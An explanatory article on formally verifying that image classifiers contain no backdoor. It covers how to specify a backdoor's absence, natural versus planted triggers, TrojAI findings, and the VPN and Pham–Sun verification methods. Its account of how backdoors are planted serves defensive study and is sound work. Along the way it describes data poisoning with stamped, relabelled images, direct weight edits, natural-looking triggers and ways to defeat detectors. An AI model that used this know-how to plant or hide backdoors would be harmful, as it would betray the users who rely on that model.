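# Backdoors and other security properties of neural networks as targets of formal verification

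## What is a backdoor, and what does it mean to verify a neural network?

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone has built into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On all other inputs the network works as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property on every input in a stated set, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. Engineers have long verified conventional software and hardware this way, and researchers have more recently extended the methods to neural networks. An obvious goal is to prove that a given network contains no backdoor, but much of the difficulty lies in defining "contains no backdoor" precisely enough to prove.

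### Classifiers and adversarial examples

Most proofs so far concern classifiers, networks that assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. A classifier is a function N that takes a vector of m numbers and returns n scores, one for each label. The label it assigns to an input x, written L(x), is the one with the highest score. For images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, m is 28 × 28 = 784, one brightness value per pixel, and n is 10.

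The function is a chain of layers. Each hidden layer takes a vector v from the layer before it and computes σ(Av + b), where the matrix A holds the weights, the vector b holds the biases, and the activation function σ acts on each entry separately. The most popular activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer is affine, meaning that it computes Av + b without applying σ. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the labels fit a set of examples, and verification usually starts after training, when the weights and biases are fixed.

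Networks like this have a well-known weakness. A small change to an input, sometimes too small for a person to see, can flip the label. The altered input is an adversarial example. The property that rules such examples out around one given input x is local robustness:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, L(x′) = L(x).

In words, the network gives every input within distance ε of x the same label it gives x. The distance is most often the largest change to any single pixel, so ε = 2/255 allows each pixel to change by up to two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The property covers only one image at a time, and a network can satisfy it at x even if it mislabels x.

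### Backdoors

A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants in a neural network and can then exploit by making the same change to almost any input. An adversarial example instead exploits a weakness that training left by accident, and the attacker normally has to work out a new change for each input. The standard example of a backdoor is BadNets, an attack that Tianyu Gu and colleagues published in 2017. They trained a traffic-sign recogniser that handled ordinary signs normally but classified a stop sign with a small sticker as a speed-limit sign. The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label, the output the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present.

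Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, describe how an attacker can plant a backdoor in a network that classifies images of digits. The attacker picks a pattern, such as a small white square in the top-left corner, stamps it on some of the training images, perhaps 20%, and changes the labels of those images to the target label. Training then runs as usual. The network learns to recognize digits, but it also learns that a white square in the corner means, for example, "7". Testing its accuracy on clean images doesn't reveal the backdoor, because none of them has the square.

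In data poisoning, an attacker alters the training data so that training on it creates the backdoor. An attacker with access to the trained network can instead edit its weights directly. Inspecting the training data does not help defend against this second attack.

A backdoor's trigger rarely works on every image, so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of inputs that receive the target label once the trigger is added. Pham and Sun define verifying the absence of a backdoor as showing that no trigger of a given shape has a success rate of at least θ, where the user chooses θ. A network whose most successful trigger works 85% of the time therefore passes when θ is 90%. Requiring that no trigger ever work on any image would be hopeless, because nearly every network has some image whose label a small patch can change.

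### Proving something about every input

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, and a condition that the outputs must meet. Local robustness is one example. Another comes from ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft, and the properties to verify restrict which advisories it may give for stated ranges of those numbers.

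Trying every input is infeasible even for tiny images. If each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit may stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ variants, about 10³⁷⁴. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes testing as giving up provable guarantees in exchange for a lighter computation. A verifier instead has to reason about the whole set of allowed inputs at once. It may prove the property, find a counterexample (an allowed input on which the property fails), or return "unknown".

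Two words describe how far to trust those answers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define a verifier as sound if the property really holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. A verifier is complete if it reports "true" in every case where the property holds. Either quality is easy to get alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and a program that always answers "true" is complete. A less silly case is a program that searches hard for an adversarial example and answers "true" if it finds none. Szász and colleagues point out that such a program is complete, since there is nothing to find when the network is robust. It is not sound, because a failed search proves nothing. For security, soundness is the one to insist on: an "unknown" wastes time, while a false "true" lets the attacker through. (Even a sound verifier can be wrong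 about the running program, whose rounding errors differ from the exact arithmetic of the proof.)

The simplest sound method is interval bound propagation. Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons, whose outputs serve directly as the scores for labels A and B:

score of A = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

score of B = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

At the input (2, 1) the scores are 3 and 1, so the label is A. If each coordinate may change by up to 0.4, then x₁ lies in [1.6, 2.4] and x₂ lies in [0.6, 1.4]. The sum x₁ + x₂ therefore lies in [2.2, 3.8], and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [1.6 − 1.4, 2.4 − 0.6] = [0.2, 1.8]. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs don't change either value. The margin, score A minus score B, is at least 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4. The label is therefore A for all of the infinitely many inputs in the square, which proves local robustness at ε = 0.4 using only a few additions and subtractions.

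If we widen the square to ε = 0.6, the sum lies in [1.8, 4.2] and the difference in [−0.2, 2.2], which the ReLU clips to [0, 2.2]. The lower bound on the margin is now 1.8 − 2.2 = −0.4, so the proof fails. The network is still robust, since the true range of the margin is [0.8, 3.2]. The bound is too low because the method pairs the smallest possible score for A, which needs x₁ = 1.4, with the largest possible score for B, which needs x₁ = 2.6, and no single input can produce both. The computed interval for the margin, [−0.4, 4.2], is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every margin the network can produce and some that it cannot. Over-approximation keeps the method sound, because a set that contains every possible output cannot miss a bad one, but it also makes the method incomplete.

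We can fix this by splitting the problem into cases. The first neuron's input is always positive here, so only the second neuron is in doubt. If it is on, the margin equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.8. If it is off, label B scores zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.8. The margin is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. Alternating between quickly computed bounds and case splits is called branch and bound, and given enough time it can make a verifier complete for ReLU networks. At ε = 1.2, splitting can't prove the property because the property is false. The input (2, −0.2) is a counterexample, since its scores are 1.8 and 2.2 and the network therefore assigns it label B.

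### How hard it is, and how far verifiers get

One undecided neuron meant two cases, but k undecided neurons can mean 2ᵏ, and image classifiers have thousands of neurons. Tighter bounds settle many neurons without splitting into cases, but nobody expects a method that always avoids this exponential growth. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves any NP-complete problem quickly in the worst case, and a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all of them.

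For one test set in VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, a generator turns a logical formula into a ReLU network with one hidden layer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Some allowed input raises the network's first output to 1 exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. An exact verifier that was always fast would therefore also be a fast solver for logical satisfiability, the classic NP-complete problem.

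Typical cases have been easier than worst-case hardness might suggest. In the competition, each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150, which reflects the importance of soundness in the field. In 2026 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks with a limit of about two minutes per task. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

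The total of 94% somewhat overstates what the field can do. Nearly a third of the tasks involve sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases) and 30 inputs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, the networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the winner settled 80% of the tasks. The organisers' hardest robustness set used networks trained specifically to be provable, and the winner settled 38 of its 60 tasks. A low score was to be expected there, because the same tool had already failed to settle three in ten of those tasks with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

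A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its tasks, proving 17 and refuting one. These tasks allowed changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. In the same year, the tool settled only 62.5% of the tasks on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Transformers are the architecture behind large language models, and these two had been cut down to very few layers to make verification more feasible. The two results are not directly comparable, because the team behind α,β-CROWN proposed the transformer tasks and had removed the easy cases. Still, a verifier's success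 on a narrow question about a huge network is weak evidence that it can handle a small network whose architecture is difficult to verify.

### What makes a property a security property

The ACAS Xu properties are about safety, where a dangerous combination of sensor readings might arise by chance. A security property assumes an adversary who deliberately picks the worst case, so a failure rate of one in a million gives little protection if the attacker can find the input that fails. The definition of local robustness suits security because its "for all" covers every input the attacker may choose within the stated limits, though none outside them.

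The other half of the definition is what the attacker could damage. In computer security, this is traditionally divided into integrity, confidentiality and availability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses nearly the same division in AI 100-2, its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but replaces confidentiality with privacy. Adversarial examples and backdoors attack integrity, since they make the model give outputs that the attacker chose. Recovering private training records by querying a model attacks confidentiality, and poisoning the data until the model is useless to everybody attacks availability.

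Adversarial examples and backdoors both attack a network's integrity. With an adversarial example, the network has not been tampered with, and the attacker can only change the input, within a distance that the defender can specify. With a backdoor, the attacker has also influenced the network itself, and only the attacker knows the trigger. Pham and Sun have verified the absence of backdoors in small digit classifiers, but none of the applications that Ladner and colleagues list for the 2026 competition is backdoor detection. Verifying that a network has no backdoor requires a statement about several runs of the same network, because a single trigger has to work on many images. The competition's standard language for properties could not express such statements until 2026.

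## Why is the absence of a backdoor harder to specify than robustness?

Specifying local robustness requires only an input and a distance, because the network's own label for that input serves as the right answer. Specifying the absence of a backdoor also requires deciding which input changes count as triggers, what effect a trigger must not have, how often and on which inputs that effect must occur to count as a backdoor, and what baseline to compare it with. The property also has a different logical form, which causes difficulty even before anyone makes these decisions.

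### One trigger for many inputs

Sun, Usman and colleagues (2022), in *VPN*, write down what it means to poison a classifier successfully. Let T be a finite set of test images that the network classifies correctly, t a target label, and τ an operation that stamps a fixed pattern at a fixed place on an image. The attack has succeeded if

there is a τ such that, for all x in T, L(τ(x)) = t.

The user may also tolerate a chosen number of misses. The absence of a backdoor is the negation:

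for all allowed τ, there is an x in T such that L(τ(x)) ≠ t,

or, if the user tolerates j misses, there are more than j such images.

Adversarial examples and backdoors differ in the order of "for all" and "there is". If every image has some change that turns it into a 7, the network is open to adversarial examples, as nearly all networks are. It also has a backdoor, or something that works just like one, if the same change turns every image into a 7. A verifier that examines the images one at a time can't distinguish these cases.

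A small example shows why. Suppose a network labels a number "positive" or "negative" by its sign, and the inputs 0.2 and −0.2 can both be shifted by any δ between −0.3 and 0.3. A shift of −0.3 flips the label of the first input and a shift of 0.3 flips the label of the second, so the network is not robust at either input. Yet no single shift flips both labels. The margin is 0.2 + δ for the first label and 0.2 − δ for the second, and these always add up to 0.4, so at least one of them is 0.2 or more. Checking each input separately gives a worst-case margin of −0.1 for both, but doesn't show that the two worst cases need opposite shifts.

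*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) makes this point about universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is one fixed input change that alters the network's output on most inputs, and it works even on networks that nobody has modified (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, 2020). When two images each have an adversarial perturbation of their own, a verifier that ignores the link between the two runs cannot prove that no single perturbation works on both. Banerjee and Singh's verifier computes a linear lower bound on the margin for each image, then searches for a weighted average of the bounds that stays at zero or above for every allowed perturbation. Adding the two margins in the small case works the same way.

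Checking k images therefore means verifying k copies of the network that share one trigger. This is still an ordinary verification problem, with the shared trigger as the only unknown and k conditions joined by "or" as the property. But k copies have k times as many neurons, so an exact method may have to check many more cases. Banerjee and Singh consider the exact approach practically infeasible even for small networks, so their own method is sound but incomplete.

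A backdoor also threatens inputs that nobody has collected yet, and for those the "or" has no end. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) uses a probability instead. It defines a network's worst-case robustness as the smallest γ such that, for every perturbation in the allowed range, the probability of changing the label of a random input is at most γ. Written the same way, the absence of a backdoor with success rate θ becomes

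for all allowed τ, the probability that L(τ(x)) = t is below θ when x comes from D,

where D is the distribution of inputs. Here the quantifiers alternate: for every trigger there must be enough inputs that resist it, and they may be different inputs for each trigger. A single input refutes local robustness, and anyone can run the network on it to check. What refutes the absence of a backdoor is a trigger, and confirming it means estimating its success over a whole population. Nobody can write down D for photographs, so someone has to draw samples. Banerjee and Singh rely on an earlier theorem that turns a result for k random images into a statistical estimate for the distribution, which makes the final guarantee part proof and part confidence statement.

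### A backdoor in three inputs

Take a network with three inputs between 0 and 1 and the score

s = x₁ + x₂ − 1 + 5 max(0, x₃ − 0.75).

The network outputs label 1 if s is positive and label 0 otherwise. When x₃ is at most 0.75, the last term is zero, so the label depends only on whether x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.

At the point (0.2, 0.3, 0.1), the score s is −0.5. If each coordinate can change by up to 0.1, then x₁ is at most 0.3, x₂ is at most 0.4 and x₃ is at most 0.2, so s is at most −0.3. The label stays 0, which proves local robustness at radius 0.1. But overwriting x₃ with 1 makes the last term 1.25 and the score x₁ + x₂ + 0.25. This is positive for every input, so overwriting that one coordinate gives every input label 1.

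A larger radius doesn't help. Once the radius passes 0.25, the label at this point can change because x₁ + x₂ passes 1, as it should. Changing x₃ alone flips the label only if x₃ rises from 0.1 to above 0.85, which requires a radius above 0.75. The robustness proof therefore fails because of a correct label change long before the radius is large enough to include the trigger.

Suppose next that x₁ and x₂ are sensor readings, label 1 stops a machine, and x₃ is an emergency flag that the engineers documented in the manual. The same function, with the same weights, is now correct, and a network that did *not* output 1 when x₃ = 1 would be faulty. So no analysis of the function alone can settle whether it contains a backdoor, because that depends on what x₃ is for.

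### What the specifier has to choose

Verifying that a network has no backdoor requires specifying the class of triggers, the forbidden behaviour, the success threshold, the input distribution and the clean reference. A poor choice of any of these can make the property false for almost every useful network, or true for some networks that have backdoors.

If the class of triggers includes overwriting any one coordinate, the three-input network has a second trigger, x₁ = 1. Even without the x₃ term, this makes the score equal to x₂, which is positive for practically every input, so the backdoor-free rule "x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1" fails the specification. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) points out a similar problem with images: replacing 80% of a picture with part of a picture from another class will very likely make a network assign the other class. Stricter limits on trigger size do not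 fully solve this. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran competitions in detecting backdoors through its TrojAI programme, and in one round the planted patches covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let a scanner search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it raised false alarms on over 400 of the 552 clean models. A lower limit reduces false alarms but misses the larger planted patches. TrojAI also used triggers that recolour the whole image, which no limit on patch size covers.

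Triggers that vary from image to image make the specification even harder. If τ may be any function of the image, limited only in how much it changes the image, then "one τ works on every image" means the same as "every image has a change that works", because the attacker can define τ separately for each image. The order of the quantifiers then no longer matters, and ordinary adversarial examples count as a backdoor. Pham and Sun exclude such triggers, noting that verifying their absence would include verifying local robustness. But *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes some published attacks that compute the trigger's pattern and position from each image, and a specification limited to fixed stamps doesn't cover them.

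Robustness forbids any change of label, but a backdoor specification has to define which changes to forbid. In the small case with the inputs 0.2 and −0.2, no shift changes both labels, but a shift of 0.3 gives both inputs the label "positive". The network therefore satisfies a specification that forbids changing every label but violates one that forbids giving every input the same label. A specification that forbids only triggers that work on all inputs misses those that turn one class into another and leave the other classes unchanged. With ten equally common classes, such a trigger changes the labels of only a tenth of the inputs, far below any usual threshold. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a backdoor that makes a model for counting the faces in a photo identify particular people instead, which no single target label can describe. A specification that forbids x₃ from ever deciding the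 outcome is too broad, because it would also forbid the emergency flag.

The threshold θ can also be too low or too high. In the three-input network, let x₁ and x₂ be uniformly random and x₃ normally low. Half of all inputs get label 1 anyway, so a "trigger" that changes nothing has a success rate of 50%, and the property is false for any θ up to 50%. If the attacker can raise x₃ only to 0.85, the trigger works on 87.5% of inputs, so the network passes at θ = 90%. The specifier can avoid the first problem by counting only inputs whose correct label isn't the target.

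Real networks are harder to separate into clean and backdoored. Tao and colleagues searched 20 ordinary models for the image set CIFAR-10 and found small patches that worked on 76% to 96% of test images, depending on the model. The rate was 95% on a model with the common ResNet-18 architecture. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a ResNet-18 for the same image set, and it worked 93.5% of the time. The triggers are of different kinds, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a threshold of 94% applied to both would have rejected the clean model and passed the backdoored one.

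The choice of D matters as much as the others. If D is uniform over all possible pixel values, nearly every sample is visual noise, and a network may well give all noise the same label. If that is the target label, a trigger that changes nothing succeeds on nearly every sample. The same happens if the test images are all sevens and the target label is 7. A sample without stop signs will never reveal a trigger that works only on stop signs.

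The clean reference is needed because a trigger matters only if the label it produces is wrong. Robustness is defined by comparing the network with itself, whereas Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compare the backdoored model with a normal model that gives the correct label whether or not the trigger is present. If the specification requires exact agreement with a normal model, practically every network fails, because models from two clean training runs rarely agree on all inputs. But a reference trained on the same data may share the network's weakness, and the comparison could then easily miss the trigger. Tao and colleagues found triggers for three clean CIFAR-10 models and tried them on other architectures trained on the same images, where most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time.

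### Behaviour, reference, process or intent

Researchers mean at least four different things when they call a model backdoored. Some define the term by behaviour, so that a model has a backdoor if a trigger exists. In Tao and colleagues' careful version of this definition, the model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, and a single transformation must send most inputs to the attacker's label without changing how a person would classify them. The condition about human classification would keep the emergency flag from counting as a backdoor, since a person who knows the machine would also change the answer when the flag is up. But it relies on a "human function" that, as the team acknowledges, nobody can write down. In practice they replace it with a distance, such as the number of changed pixels or the change in an image's colour style. A verifier can compute these distances, but they can't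 be used to distinguish a legitimate flag from a trigger.

Under a definition by reference, such as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's, a model is backdoored if it behaves differently from a clean model in a way that favours the attacker. Whether the three-input network is backdoored then depends entirely on whether the clean model was supposed to respond to the flag.

Under a definition by process, a backdoored model is one that honest training would not have produced. Cryptographers use a version of this definition when they compare a suspect model with the models that a particular training algorithm generates. TrojAI also labelled models as trojaned or clean according to how they were trained. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes 19,264 models that the organisers trained themselves, roughly half of them with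 trojans. The organisers therefore knew which models were trojaned, but someone who downloads a model has only the file, without a record of its training.

Requiring intent makes the definition even stricter. The TrojAI team that studied accidental weaknesses preferred to call them "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model. That's a reasonable use of the word, but a verifier can't check for intent, because an engineer who forgot to document the emergency flag would deliver the same weights as an attacker who hid it.

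Choudhary and colleagues try to define a clean classifier by its behaviour alone. They call a classifier functionally clean if it performs its intended task on clean inputs and has no attacker-planted trigger that induces targeted behaviour. They also count as clean any classifier that gives every input the same label as a clean one does. They need this rule because a downloaded network comes with a single set of weights and no natural distribution of clean weights to compare it with. So they create a distribution by adding random noise to the weights of a benign network, with the noise calibrated so that no label changes. Every noisy copy is therefore clean, even though no training run produced it.

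The definition isn't purely behavioural. An honest network with an accidental trigger is clean because nobody planted the trigger. If an attacker deliberately builds a second network that gives the same labels on every input, that network is backdoored because its trigger was planted, but clean under the rule about identical labels. The proof still holds, since it needs only a benign network to start from, but a verifier can't apply the definition without knowing a model's history. The conditions that Choudhary and colleagues set for a successful attack don't distinguish planted triggers from accidental ones either. They require that one small perturbation send nearly all inputs to the target label and that accuracy on clean inputs hardly drop. An untouched network with a strong enough universal perturbation towards one label meets both conditions.

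### Can a planted trigger be told from a natural feature?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) study how to find poisoned examples in training data. They argue that, without assumptions, a backdoor trigger can't be distinguished from an ordinary feature of the data. In their view a trigger is just a feature, meaning something that an image either has or lacks, and an attacker can choose one that already occurs in honest data.

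Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. Models trained on the result were more likely to answer "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture of something else. The poisoned examples are correctly labelled pictures of cats in hats, so it is hard to say what a detector should flag. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to change the training data at all. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and earlier work had found that adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to answer "deer".

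The argument also applies to trained networks. If an attacker's dataset is identical to one that an honest collector might have gathered, training on either with the same procedure and the same random choices gives the same weights. Inspecting those weights therefore cannot reveal whether the data came from an attacker.

How much this rules out depends on how often attackers can use natural-looking triggers. Few honest datasets contain hundreds of stop signs with the same sticker and the label "speed limit", and a defender may reasonably assume so. Khaddaj and colleagues don't object to assumptions. They object to leaving them unstated, and they show how each of the usual ones fails:

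- Some defences assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters inside the network, and an attacker who knows this can train the network so that they don't.
- Others assume a small trigger, which the hat is not.
- Others assume that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones, but an attacker can poison with correctly labelled images.
- Defences that certify a limited number of poisoned examples assume that common features are enough for good accuracy, while real models also depend on rare ones.

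They propose assuming that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the training data. For a given feature, let g(k) be the average performance of models trained on exactly k examples with that feature, measured on examples that have it. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the gain from one more example. A planted trigger should be strong, because it has to change the model's behavior using only a small number of examples. They estimated these quantities in a simple case by putting a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and training 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

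Finding the strongest feature in a dataset is useful because it shows where a model is easiest to manipulate, but it doesn't show whether anyone has tried to manipulate it, since a dataset that nobody has touched also has a strongest feature. The assumption that a planted feature is the strongest can still be defended, because any stronger feature would make a better trigger and a defender would have no reason to go after the planted one first.

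### Natural trojans in the TrojAI models

A natural trojan is a trigger-like weakness that arises in ordinary training, with no attacker. Natural trojans mattered to TrojAI because they could distort its scores. Reese and colleagues explain why the usual definition of a trojan is awkward for detection. A network that consistently gets one class wrong may contain a trojan or just be badly trained, and a patch that fools the network may be a trigger or an adversarial example. To make these cases easier to tell apart, the organisers made their models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. False alarms remained a major problem, and the competing teams had to build filters against them.

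One analysis identified the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. Over the first twelve rounds, these made up 126 of 1,730 clean models, about 7%, and as many as 14% in single rounds. The analysts called them only candidates, since a false alarm doesn't prove that a model has an exploitable weakness. In some rounds, the candidates had received more adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed inputs) than other clean models. This training was supposed to make trojans stand out and may also have contributed to the false alarms, but the analysts did not establish a cause.

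A more direct test used the traffic-sign models of round 11. The researchers optimised patches to make each model, clean or trojaned, misclassify signs in a consistent way. The patch's position and size mattered a lot. In 256-by-256-pixel images, a 48-pixel square in the background nearly always worked, even though it covers only 3.5% of the picture, because the model apparently treated it as the main sign. A 16-pixel square usually worked less than 20% of the time.

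The fairest comparison involved small patches on the sign itself, where TrojAI had placed its own triggers. On some trojaned models, the optimisation recovered the planted trigger. Once the researchers set those cases aside, clean and trojaned models gave similar results. No such patch succeeded more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers worked on almost every image. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not interfere with the programme's scoring. That is fair for these models, but the organisers had created this gap by making their triggers nearly perfect and hardening their clean models.

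Tao and colleagues found 315 natural trojans in 56 clean models that people had published for ordinary use, with at least one in each model. In one sentiment classifier, inserting the word "tomatoes" flipped the predicted sentiment of 90% of test reviews. Some of the 315 fit the definition of a trojan only loosely. One type replaces half of the image with half of an image from another class. It works on nearly 100% of images, but a person might well change the label too. The small patches are harder to dismiss. One covered 0.9% of the image and caused a model to assign 94% of ImageNet's validation images to a single class.

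Natural trojans need not look like patches. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. Football pitches are more common at schools than at military bases, so the model may learn to associate a pitch with the label "school". An adversary could then disguise a base by building a pitch on it. The researchers searched for such weaknesses by taking images of one class and comparing the model's error rates on those with and without an attribute that shouldn't matter. In a satellite-image classifier with 67% accuracy, the error rate for military facilities differed by 14.3 standard errors between images taken from 8:00 to 9:00 and those taken at other times.

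That difference is too large to be chance, even though the researchers picked the most extreme of many time windows. But the number of standard errors measures how certain a difference is, and a large sample can make a modest difference very certain. The calculation also assumes that the attributes are independent of one another and of the class. If the photographs taken at 8:00 come mostly from particular regions, the hour isn't what causes the model's errors.

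The programme has no measurements of natural trojans in large language models. The relevant chapter defines them as harmful behaviour that a model picks up from biases or chance correlations in untampered data, but its experiments use models with planted trigger words. In tests with five prompts per trigger, two trojaned Gemma-2 models assigned more attention to their own trigger words than a clean model did.

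### Fixing every trigger, whoever made it

Tao and colleagues take the view that if a trigger lets an attacker control a model, its origin doesn't matter. They compare triggers to software vulnerabilities, which engineers repair whether a saboteur planted them or a programmer overlooked them. This view has a great advantage for verification because it removes process and intent from the specification and leaves a property of the network's behaviour.

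Honestly trained models would also fail this specification, including all 56 in the study. Retraining repairs them only partly, and it lowers their accuracy. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model on triggers that they generated during the retraining. Accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%, and the success rate of small patches fell from 95% to 27%. Triggers that change the style of the whole image still worked 73% of the time, and the half-and-half pictures still worked every time. When the model was retrained against style changes instead, small patches still worked 82% of the time. A model can therefore meet the specification for one class of triggers and still be vulnerable to another.

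Liu and colleagues object that some natural triggers are inevitable. They found a 25-by-25-pixel patch, showing what looks like the eye and beak of a junco, that made a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. The two birds look alike, and any model that separates them must respond to such details. Calling this a backdoor blames the supplier for a natural similarity. It also hides information that the user needs, because a natural weakness calls for caution or better data, whereas a planted trigger means that the supplier, or somebody upstream, is hostile and that the user should discard the model.

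Distinguishing natural triggers from planted ones can also make a scanner miss backdoors. Liu and colleagues treat a trigger as natural if it consists largely of features that already separate the two classes. Adding this test to an existing scanner removed 78% to 100% of its false alarms, but the scanner also missed up to 30% more of the planted triggers. Such a test may miss a backdoor if the attacker uses the target class's own features as the trigger.

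Pham and Sun define the absence of a backdoor by the network's behaviour alone, so a working trigger of the given shape counts as a backdoor whether or not anyone planted it. Their method found such triggers in some networks that nobody had poisoned.

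## How can a verifier prove that no trigger of a given shape exists?

In 2022, Youcheng Sun and colleagues published VPN, a method for this problem, and Pham and Jun Sun published another. In both methods, a trigger is a small patch that overwrites the same pixels with the same values in every image. Both methods consider only a finite set of images instead of every possible input, which makes the problem much easier.

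*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows how hard the problem is without that replacement. Given a ReLU network, a fixed patch position, a finite list of allowed pixel values and a region of inputs described by linear inequalities, the problem is to decide whether some way of filling in the patch gives every input in the region the target label. This problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a complexity class one level above NP. A proposed solution to an NP problem can be checked quickly, but checking a proposed trigger here means confirming that it works on every input in the region, which is an ordinary verification problem and already hard. With K fixed images, the check takes only K runs of the network, so the problem is in NP. The result then covers only those K images, and extending it to others requires statistics.

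An exact answer for the whole region might not be very useful anyway. If the region allows all pixel values, almost every image in it is noise, and a single noise image on which the trigger fails makes the answer "no".

### VPN: search on one image, test on the rest

The user of VPN supplies a set T of correctly classified images, a patch size and k, the number of misses to tolerate. VPN then works as follows:

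1. Pick an image from T, a position for the patch and a target label. Treat the pixels in the patch as unknowns and keep all the others as they are.
2. Ask an ordinary verifier whether any values of the unknown pixels give this image the target label. If there are none, go on to the next label or position.
3. If the verifier returns values, stamp them on the other images in T. If they miss at most k images, report them as a trigger.
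4. Otherwise add a constraint that excludes exactly those values, and ask again.

In principle, this procedure can also prove that no trigger exists. A trigger that fails on at most k images must work on at least one of any k + 1 images. If VPN has tried every position and label on k + 1 images and found nothing, no such trigger of that size exists.

The fourth step is a serious weakness in practice because it removes only one combination of pixel values at a time. A 3-by-3 grey patch has 256⁹ combinations, about 5 × 10²¹. If many patches fool the network on one image but not on the others, VPN will never finish ruling them out. VPN also tries the label that the image already has, and nearly any patch values produce that label, so the loop runs until it reaches its time limit. The published algorithm then returns "invalid", the same result as when the verifier has proved that no values exist,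 and it counts both cases as evidence that there is no trigger. An implementation that followed the algorithm exactly could therefore declare a network free of triggers because the verifier ran out of time.

This doesn't affect the experiments, because Sun and colleagues used VPN only to look for triggers. For MNIST, they used 16 images and set k to 15, so a patch had to work on only one image, the one VPN started from. VPN therefore found an adversarial patch for a single image, and they then measured how well it worked on others.

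VPN often worked very well on poisoned networks. For MNIST, the team poisoned four networks so that a white square would trigger the label 7. Two were small, with ten layers of 10 or 20 neurons, and two were convolutional, with about 75,000 and 746,000 parameters. Using the verifier Marabou, VPN found four 3-by-3 triggers on the small networks. When these triggers were added to test images, the networks they came from labeled between 94.7% and 96.7% of the images as 7. The convolutional networks, which were too large to search directly, did so for between 39.9% and 81.1% of images with the same triggers.

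The traffic-sign results were weaker. The planted trigger, a Firefox logo, made the network output "turn right" every time. Using another verifier, nnenum, VPN took 5,108 seconds to find a patch that worked on a little over 30% of the images. On a larger network trained on the same poisoned data, the patch worked on 60%. Both rates are far above chance for 43 classes, but VPN had clearly not recovered the planted trigger.

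In a cleanly trained MNIST network, VPN also found a patch that sent 57.3% of the images to the label 2, and 68.2% on a second clean network. Both rates are higher than some of the rates the transferred triggers reached on poisoned networks.

A good way to find triggers in a large network is to train a small network on the same data, search the small network for triggers, and test whether they work on the large one. This is much less useful for proving that no trigger exists, because the large network may have one even if the small network doesn't. Ruling this out would take a further argument about how the two networks are related. Sun and colleagues suggest where such an argument might come from but don't supply one.

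### Pham and Sun: shared pixels and conflicting constraints

Pham and Sun put all the images into one query. For each position of the patch (a 3-by-3 patch has 26 × 26 = 676 positions in an MNIST image), they introduce one variable for each patch pixel and use the same variables for every image. They then write one constraint per image. It requires that

- the patch pixels equal the shared variables, and all other pixels keep the values they have in this image;
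- the network's outputs stay within bounds that a verifier has computed;
- the target label gets the highest score.

A trigger that works on all K images satisfies all K constraints at once. If a solver shows that the constraints conflict, there is no such trigger at that position.

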